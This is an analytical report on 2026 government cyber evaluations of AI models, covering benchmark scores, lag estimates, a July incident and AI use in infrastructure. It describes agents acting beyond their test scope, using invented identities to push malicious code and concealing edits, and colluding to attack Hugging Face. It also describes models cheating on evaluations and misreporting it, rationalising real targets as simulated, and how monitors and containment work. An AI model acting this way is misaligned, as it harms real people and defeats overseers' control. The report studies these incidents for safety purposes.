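The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They ran only a few tests because of how the model was hosted.

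One main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it achieves, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. The other main test was The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended company network.

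| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws exploited to run any program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The 76% average comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and the figure of zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder.

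A score of 32% means that Kimi K3 reached about five of the 16 milestones per flaw. It never reached the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target, but someone skilled might still be able to finish what the model started. Its failure on all 41 flaws also doesn't show that it can't reach that outcome, because a model that succeeded on 7% of such flaws would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

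The complete attack on The Last Ones is more worrying for organisations with old, badly maintained networks. Only closed models had finished the range in the institutes' earlier tests. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. With one success in ten attempts, its true success rate on the range could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

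Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. CAISI had examined refusals in more detail two weeks earlier, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known ways around a model's refusals. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks that asked it to build working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Refusals that depend on the user stating a malicious purpose offer little protection, because an attacker can leave it out.

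### CAISI's combined score

CAISI also puts models on a single scale, even if they took different tests. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the students and test tasks as the questions:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model succeeds, θ is its ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function that METR and AISI use for time horizons. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. Time horizons require data on how long tasks take humans, but this method doesn't, because CAISI infers a task's difficulty from how often models fail it.

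CAISI then stretches the scale so that a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of success. If R is the model's score and D is the task's difficulty in the same points, the odds are:

p / (1 − p) = 10^((R − D)/400)

If a model solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model rated 400 points higher has ten times those odds, or 10 to 1, so it solves the task about 91% of the time. If the weaker model solves a harder task 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. The stronger model's odds are 10 to 9, so it solves that task about 53% of the time. The same gap in points therefore produces different gaps in success rates, depending on the task.

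In a CAISI comparison covering hacking and four other subjects, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On tasks where DeepSeek's model solves half, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93%.

Using a single scale means assuming that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. CAISI chose this version of the method because it was simple and predicted results well. The assumption can still fail for a particular model. In AISI's tests, for example, DeepSeek V4-Pro did well on isolated puzzles but poorly on a simulated network.

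Kimi K3's combined cyber score has a wider margin of error than the other models' because it comes only from ExploitBench. If each of the 41 flaws gave a single yes-or-no result, a model with a true success rate of 32% would usually score between about 18% and 46%. That range covers about 240 points on CAISI's scale. The 16 milestones provide more information than a yes or no, but they overlap, since a model that misses an early one will usually miss the later ones too.

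More V8 tasks would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not show whether Kimi K3 is equally good at attacking websites or breaking codes. CAISI scored the other models on more tasks, which covered a wider range of hacking skills. The details of a test can also affect the score. CAISI's report of 8 July gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, while the joint assessment gave it 24%. The difference of about 2.6 points is nearly three times that standard error, and the joint assessment does not explain it.

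### How long the lag is

Estimates of the lag range from three months to ten. Some of the disagreement disappears once hacking is separated from general ability.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, including hacking | About 8 months |
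| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | About 4½ months |

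CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by eight months, but hacking made up only a fifth of the weight in that estimate, which also covered software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. AISI tested the same model on hacking alone and found it comparable on narrow tasks to a closed model released five months earlier. The eight-month figure is therefore a poor guide to how long defenders have to prepare.

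The choice of tests matters just as much. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months older, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and some of the tasks were not public. A developer can choose tests on which its model does well, or train on material close to public test questions.

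Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models lag by an average of four months in general ability. Its later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, found a longer lag in hacking. CAISI, however, judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind in general ability and four in hacking. There is no good evidence yet that open-weight models are consistently further behind in one than in the other.

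Epoch AI and AISI may also be counting from different dates. AISI compares the release dates of two similar models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's estimate as comparing "today's best open-weight model" with the best closed models of six to seven months before. Z.ai was already offering GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Epoch AI counted back from mid-October, the lag when the model first appeared was four to five months, which is within AISI's range.

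The lag between release dates shows how soon attackers are likely to get the abilities of today's closed models. The lag on a particular day shows how far an attacker using the best available open-weight model is behind the closed models. This second lag falls when a new open-weight model comes out, then grows as closed models improve until the next open-weight release.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, 93 days behind in general ability. AISI estimated a longer lag of about four and a half months. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, AISI compared it with a model that Anthropic had released in June. AISI used Zero Energy and two versions of a new range called Doing Life, a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software and other basic protections.

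| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, starting inside the network | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced, starting outside it | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, AISI could not rule out a modest difference between the models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that each successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost about the same, the cost per success would be around $140 on the easier version of Doing Life and $420 on the harder one.

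In July AISI warned that the lag it had measured did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that open-weight models are catching up at about the same pace as before. Faisal reports that AISI now expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which finished Zero Energy in every run. If the lag is four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between mid-March and mid-June, though one large advance by either side could easily change that.

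### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyber attacks from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The company also trained a version that kept this material and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

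| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than K3. On CAISI's scale, the unfiltered version would be about 510 points above K3 and the released one about 370, so filtering removed a little over a quarter of the improvement. Moonshot launched the two models 14 weeks apart, so if ability had risen steadily, filtering would have undone only about four weeks of progress. This estimate is crude because it treats an average over many tasks as if it were one task.

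The filtering may have had a limited effect because Moonshot did not build the model from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training added. If the filtering applied only to the added training, the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about attacks. General programming skill also helps with hacking, and Moonshot deliberately improved that skill. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so the filtering does not seem to have made it much less useful for ordinary work.

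By Moonshot's figures, the company achieved its narrow aim. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was already available and scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro, while an unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten both. The availability of other models also limits what one developer can achieve alone, since attackers can choose whichever open-weight model suits them best. They can also train K3.1 Pro's published weights on attack material, which may recover some of the lost skill.

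Filtering reduces a model's knowledge but does not teach it to refuse. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and AISI did not have to modify or trick it. Even so, Moonshot's experiment is useful because it compares two versions of the same model, which outsiders can rarely do. An institute that repeated the comparison on its own private tasks could find out whether filtering makes a model worse at carrying out whole attacks or mainly lowers its scores on tests like Moonshot's.

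### Whether the ratings serve trade policy

CAISI's orders include protecting American technology from foreign regulation, so critics have reason to suspect that its ratings of Chinese models are meant to help American companies. The timing of the Kimi K3 assessment adds to the suspicion. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observed that Washington and Beijing had spent that week "arguing about whose models we should use". Constantin reports that, in the same month, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

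CAISI's choice of comparisons also reflects national competition. Its charts compare American models with Chinese ones, although published weights pose the same risk whichever country they come from. An earlier CAISI report, published by NIST, described the release of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as a sign of growing depth in China's AI sector. The report on GLM-5.2 included Z.ai's revenue, stock market value and plans for a share listing, which are irrelevant to the model's hacking ability.

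The direction of the findings doesn't settle the matter either. The joint assessment found that Kimi K3 is far behind American models, which helps American companies sell theirs, and that it has weak safeguards, which supports restrictions on it.

The published methods are a better reason to trust the numbers. CAISI explains its scoring formula, and ExploitBench is public, so other researchers can test Kimi K3 on the same flaws. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran them on its own servers and first reproduced some of the developers' published results, to check that a faulty set-up was not lowering the models' scores. It also reported results that favoured the Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist hijacking attempts better than other Chinese open-weight models.

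AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards but tested Kimi K3 as it was. Kimi K3's safeguards are unlikely to explain its low scores, because they did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

AISI's co-authorship makes a biased result less likely, because AISI has no duty to promote American technology. But AISI is not fully independent, because it relies on American companies and Washington's goodwill for access to new models. Its separate work is therefore more persuasive than its co-authorship. Using its own hacking tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that CAISI had matched it with. AISI also reported in the same July post that the lag was getting shorter, which weakens the case for dismissing Chinese competition.

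The main finding, that Kimi K3 was well behind in July, is probably right, because Moonshot's own account also supports it. Kimi K3 solved only a third of the tasks on the company's in-house test, and Moonshot said that even K3.1 Pro remained behind the best closed models.

Accurate reports can give a misleading picture if officials choose which ones the public sees. If the reported pause on CAISI's publications applies only to American models, readers will learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind the best closed models. A report on Ergo's hacking ability and safeguards, in the same format as the one on GLM-5.2, would show whether CAISI gives it the same scrutiny.

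## The July 2026 test in which AI agents acted on real systems

Two days after publishing the Kimi K3 assessment with CAISI, AISI began a routine comparison of an old cyber range with a new one. It tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 122 runs. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag (OpenAI, 2026). Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

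AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents went outside the simulated networks and acted on real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions in its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August.

In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to other real people. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

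The breakdown by model combines AISI's figures with those in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The ten runs are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would start going out of scope by itself. Testing one agent at a time would miss the danger that what one agent leaves behind can help others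 go out of scope.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But the behaviour had begun as early as 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the agents as they worked. AISI's investigation found no harm, although some actions had limited real effects. AISI admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

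### Why the agents had internet access

A human attacker can download tools, read manuals and look up a flaw published that morning. An agent tested without internet access may fail at a task that it could complete for a real attacker, so the test would understate the danger. Realistic conditions measure a model's abilities more accurately, but they put at risk people who never agreed to take part.

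That risk grows as models improve, because an agent that can take over a company network is more likely to do serious damage online than one that can barely solve a beginner's puzzle. AISI said it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough.

AISI had some warning from an earlier hacking test, which a mistake in the set-up had made impossible to solve. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published on 21 July, describes how the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI wrote that the attempt could have succeeded if it had built those systems less securely. It then strengthened them further, but four days after the post it started another test with open internet access, which left outsiders less protected than AISI itself.

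In the July runs, a similar mistake in some of the instructions led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but this explains only part of what happened, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or explained how they were allowed to use the internet, because it assumed that their training made such instructions unnecessary.

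The programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was most surprised by the lack of network sandboxing, meaning limits on what the agents could reach online. AISI already had such limits in all its evaluations except the ones in which it told agents to hack.

### Hugging Face and other tests that got out

The same month, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. The incident was far larger than AISI's and the attack succeeded, but in both cases the agents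 were pursuing their assigned task and used one another's work. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

Anthropic found four more incidents in tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used log-in details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In a test that Irregular ran, the target's invented name happened to match a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the site at that address.

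These cases matter for AISI's remedy because their designers also intended them to be offline, and a "no internet" instruction does not block access.

### The pause and the October changes

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it announced that it had completed the first phase of its security work, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most testing. It had made three changes:

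- Agents no longer get internet access as standard, and a team that wants it has to justify it.
- Monitoring software watches each test live and can flag or block actions that are out of scope.
- Designers assume that an agent may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that it can solve the task by the intended route.

Live monitoring would probably have helped most in July, when agents went unnoticed for up to three days. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the records of its own incidents, those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. Anthropic knew what it was looking for, so these results may overstate how well its monitors work, but they are a good reason to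 judge an agent by its actions rather than its explanations.

AISI resumed most of its testing and called the changes one phase of a continuing effort. In August it was still settling the scope of an independent review by METR. It also undertook an audit of past tests, covering about 40,000 transcripts according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Such audits can easily miss incidents. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it left out a set of tests that contained the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

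Mistakes in the set-up have also continued. When AISI ran Zero Energy in November, a misconfigured router made the test easier but, as should be the case when a contained test goes wrong, exposed no one outside it.

Offline testing loses some realism because an agent can't download a specialised tool, read about a new flaw or rent a server to attack from. AISI can supply copies of common tools inside the range, but someone has to guess beforehand what an attacker would want. The loss may be modest for the strongest models, which made their own tools on Zero Energy. Even the weaker models in the international network's joint exercise scored only slightly lower without one of their tools. AISI could measure the loss by running the same tasks offline, first with a small set of tools and then with a large one.

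### Forbidden shortcuts and inflated scores

The persistence that led agents to act outside the permitted scope also makes their scores less reliable. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. For its July study, AISI used an AI monitor to read the record of each run in its cyber evaluations. Every model it examined tried to cheat in some runs. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher because the monitor can miss attempts.

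Models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat more often. When asked afterwards, models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

CAISI had found similar behaviour in late 2025, when it searched the records of its own tests. On Cybench, a set of professional-level puzzles that the joint exercise also used, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding a published answer online in three cases, and the older o3 did so in one. In another part of the analysis, every model tried to guess a flag at least once, and none guessed correctly. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were common.

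Several models also passed a test of known software flaws without exploiting the intended flaw. One model was supposed to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular weakness, but overloaded it with data instead. This is harder to dismiss than a copied answer, because a criminal who wants a server offline could do the same. A copied answer gives no evidence of how a model would do against a new target. Testers therefore need to record what the shortcut was as well as exclude it from the score.

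Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks, and reviewers then read the transcripts and sort the attempts like this:

| | No forbidden shortcut | Forbidden shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the flag | 42 | 8 |
| Did not retrieve it | 46 | 4 |

An automatic marker counts 50 flags in 100 attempts and gives a score of 50%. If reviewers count the eight flags obtained by cheating as failures, the score falls to 42%, or to 44% if they miss two of the eight. If they instead exclude all 12 attempts that involved a shortcut, the score is 42 out of 88, or 48%.

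The lowest figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks if the shortcut had not been there. For an institute judging danger, a score that is too low is at least as bad as one that is too high. The best remedy is to close the shortcut and repeat the 12 attempts. If the model then succeeded in four of them, its score would be 46%.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and said that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating had inflated them. It noted that cheating had significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Manual review makes a large error in AISI's published scores less likely, but it is slow. A single run on a cyber range can involve far more text than anyone can read, so reviewers need software to pick out the passages worth checking. In October AISI released a free tool, Transect, for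 this. Removing internet access also helps prevent cheating, because an offline agent can't look up the answer.

### Models that suspect a test

In the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the real people it was targeting were part of a simulation. This problem is different from the risk that a model will behave better than it would elsewhere, or deliberately do badly to seem less capable, because it suspects it is in a test.

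In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out how much this belief mattered. Mythos 5 again frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported in a post on the study that telling the model the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. The model's stated belief therefore explained its behaviour poorly.

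Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model wrote that nothing there was real. The July incident supports this advice, since Mythos 5 used the same excuse while it was dealing with real people.

Good behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret. Anthropic built a copy of a misconfigured test that an agent could solve only by going out of scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might have held back on the real internet, or they might have found reasons to believe that it was simulated too.

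According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of their training or because they detected that they were in a test, though both could be true. Anthropic found that more alignment exercises in training reduced a model's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, which supports the training explanation but doesn't rule out that the models also detected the test.

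Disguising a test is difficult. In April AISI put an agent in a sandbox and tried to hide its location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research. Cutting off internet access makes a test even harder to disguise, because a network with no outside connection looks less like a real company's. The October changes protect outsiders but may make it harder to learn how a model would treat them. The changes should interfere less with measuring hacking skill, unless models start to hide their ability.

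### Whether testing can endanger infrastructure

None of the actions AISI described targeted a utility or a hospital. The attempt on the open-source project came closest to threatening infrastructure, because operators of essential services use a lot of open-source software and a malicious change can reach them in an ordinary update. AISI runs few tests compared with the number of attacks criminals launched that autumn, but it uses stronger models than most criminals have, and it removes the filters.

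So an institute that tests attack skills can put infrastructure at risk, and AISI does not deny it. In August it wrote that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority in research settings, as well as from people who misuse public models. Its answer is containment, and in October it said that a test environment must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

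AISI also argued that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". That is only partly convincing, because AISI had set out to compare two ranges and learned what the agents were doing from a traffic alert. But it told the public within a week, and companies that give agents broad access to their networks needed to know. If AISI had not been testing such models, the behaviour might have been discovered first at a business where nobody was watching for it.

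Containment is the right answer because it does not depend on understanding why a model misbehaves, but outsiders have to take AISI's word that it works. The NCSC's help adds expertise but not independence, since the NCSC and AISI belong to the same government. A published review by METR would be better evidence that containment works. The Record reported that this incident and similar ones had raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment across the industry.

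Strict separation matters most for ranges that include operational technology (OT). If an agent mistook a real industrial controller for a simulated one, as happened with the website in Irregular's test, it could stop a real pump.

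## Resilience work: AI inside infrastructure, and AI used to find weaknesses first

AISI also studies what can go wrong when essential services use AI, and whether defenders can use a model's hacking skill to fix weaknesses before criminals find them. It has published much less on either question than on attacks.

### An AI adviser in a control room

Suppose a water company gives its control-room staff an AI adviser that reads the sensors and recommends pump speeds and chemical doses. An operator accepts or rejects each recommendation. If the adviser makes 200 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, operators will receive a dangerous one about every five days. If they catch 90% of these, they will still accept one about every 50 days.

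After a year of mostly good advice, the operator checks less carefully and catches only half of the adviser's mistakes, so one gets through every 10 days. If the company then buys an adviser that makes half as many mistakes, one gets through every 20 days, which is still more often than at the start. The figures are invented, but they show how a more accurate adviser can make a plant less safe if the staff come to trust it too much.

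CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes this kind of dependence as a risk. CISA and its co-authors, eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries, also fear that staff will forget how to run equipment by hand. Crews in Ukraine closed breakers manually in 2015, and a utility whose crews could no longer do that might recover more slowly from any failure, including one unrelated to AI.

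An AI adviser can also get worse without anyone tampering with it. If the company changes its pumps or treatment process, the sensor data may stop resembling the data the model learned from. False alarms also distract operators and can lead to unnecessary shutdowns.

An attacker could make the adviser dangerous by changing what it reads. If someone falsifies a chlorine reading, the adviser may work as its designers intended and still recommend a harmful dose. If the adviser is a language model that also reads maintenance notes, an attacker could hide instructions in a note, a technique called prompt injection.

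Language models that advise operators could weaken the barrier between a utility's office network and its plant. According to CISA and its partners, operators typically use predictive models close to the equipment and large language models in business networks, where they may use data exported from the plant. An intruder who controls only the office network can't send a command to a pump, but might persuade an operator to send one by altering the data that a language model there reads.

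The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against an independent source, such as another sensor or what they can see and hear. This helps catch both accidental errors and false data, unless the attacker has altered the second sensor too. The agencies also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. This advice is hard to follow in practice, because an operator who accepts nearly every recommendation has in effect let the model decide.

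The danger grows when many companies depend on the same model. Suppose 20 water companies each rely on an adviser that has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the advisers fail independently, the chance that three or more fail in the same year is about one in 1,000. If all 20 companies use the same model, and any failure affects all of them, the chance that all 20 fail at once is one in 100. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when every company fails together, none can borrow engineers and equipment from an unaffected neighbour.

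### Grants and guidance

AISI pays outside researchers to study such problems through its systemic safety grants, which it announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. More than 300 groups applied, and AISI chose 20 projects after outside reviewers and an expert panel assessed the applications, according to AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Each project received up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million, about 6% of AISI's yearly budget.

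Three of the projects are close to the control-room example:

- The science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is studying safe AI for high-hazard environments with a partner, Emlyn Square.
- Researchers at the University of Leeds are studying how AI agents make decisions and cooperate in telecommunications, where several agents could interact in ways that nobody planned.
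- King's College London is working with two robotics and maritime firms on the skills people need to build safe systems that combine software and physical machines.

AISI expected these seed grants to produce insights within 12 months. The announcement describes aims rather than findings, so it shows what AISI considered worth studying but not whether the work improved safety. Judging by their titles, only a few of the 20 projects deal with industrial equipment or communications networks. The others cover topics such as hospital software, self-driving cars, disinformation and privacy.

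AISI also has a Societal Resilience team, which monitors how people and organisations use frontier AI and reports the risks to the government. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's four starting subjects as overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. Its examples of critical decisions are those about energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications networks.

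The team plans to map where organisations use frontier AI, including uses their managers haven't approved, and to study how individual failures could spread. It also plans experiments on how people use AI in real settings. This work is closer to social science than to hacking. It addresses how much damage a failure would do, which was the step with the least evidence in AISI's case for cyber risk. But only two of the four subjects concern infrastructure, and the team has to cover very different harms.

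In the United States, NIST is writing guidance on when operators can trust AI in critical infrastructure. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed adapting NIST's general framework for managing AI risk to office IT, operational technology and industrial control systems. According to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the guidance will give operators in sectors such as energy, water and transport specific practices to consider, and NIST invited them to help shape it.

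The guidance from CISA and its partners is more developed and more practical. In a fictional example, a company wants AI to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. It must first decide whether an established technology would do the job. Its requirements for the AI system include that false alarms be rare and that data collection use no more than 80% of the network's capacity. The agencies point out that a central store of operating data is a risk, because an attacker could use it to plan a more precise attack.

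The example is weaker on risks, covering only the possibility that the company might replace equipment too early. Failing to predict a breakdown would usually be worse, because the generator would stop without warning and staff who relied on the predictions might have stopped doing their own inspections.

The nine agencies that wrote this guidance include Britain's NCSC and the NSA's AI Security Center, but no AI safety institute. The agencies know how plants work and how attackers behave, which matters most for advice of this kind. But they could not know from their own experience how often staff accept a language model's bad advice, and AISI's planned experiments could help measure that.

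### Searching their own systems first

AISI has also used AI for defence, starting with its own cloud research platform. For two weeks, its engineers used several frontier models to search a copy of the platform for configuration mistakes, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

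The engineers tried three methods. They asked a model to review the platform's source code, let an agent probe the running system by itself, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. The code review was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws. But it took the most staff time, because many of the reports were exaggerated or described choices that AISI had made deliberately, and only experienced engineers could identify those reports.

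Both of the other methods found a previously unnoticed flaw that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data by combining five steps. One model found the whole sequence for less than £150 in tokens, and the full exercise cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw. They fixed it, including on the live platform, which was also affected.

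The exercise also tested AISI's alerting systems, which were identical to those on the live platform. A basic commercial system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to use other accounts' permissions. The result came from one organisation with unusually skilled staff. Many small public bodies have only basic alerting, if any, and would probably have missed an agent like this one.

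The British government ran a larger trial on its own code. It was run by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and what was then the technology department. In weekly sessions, staff from nine organisations searched public code with frontier models, helped by specialists from AISI and the NCSC. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (June 2026) reports 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each, not counting staff time.

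The teams could build their own tools, and they got the best results by giving models narrow jobs within a fixed process. One team passed each piece of code through six AI stages, each challenging the one before, and then had a person check the result. Another ran ordinary scanning software, then used models to work out whether separate weaknesses could combine into an attack. The models could follow a flaw from one service into another, which the scanners couldn't.

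Some of the 407 findings were problems that departments already knew about and had guarded against in other ways. Others were new and serious. In one, an outsider who posted a specially written comment could run code on an automated system that supported an important government service. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

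All of this code was public, so attackers could have searched it with the same models at about the same price. The government's advantage was that it knew which services mattered and could fix what it found. Publishing code still reduces duplicated work, among other benefits, but it is safer if the owner searches the code before an attacker does.

### Project Dromos

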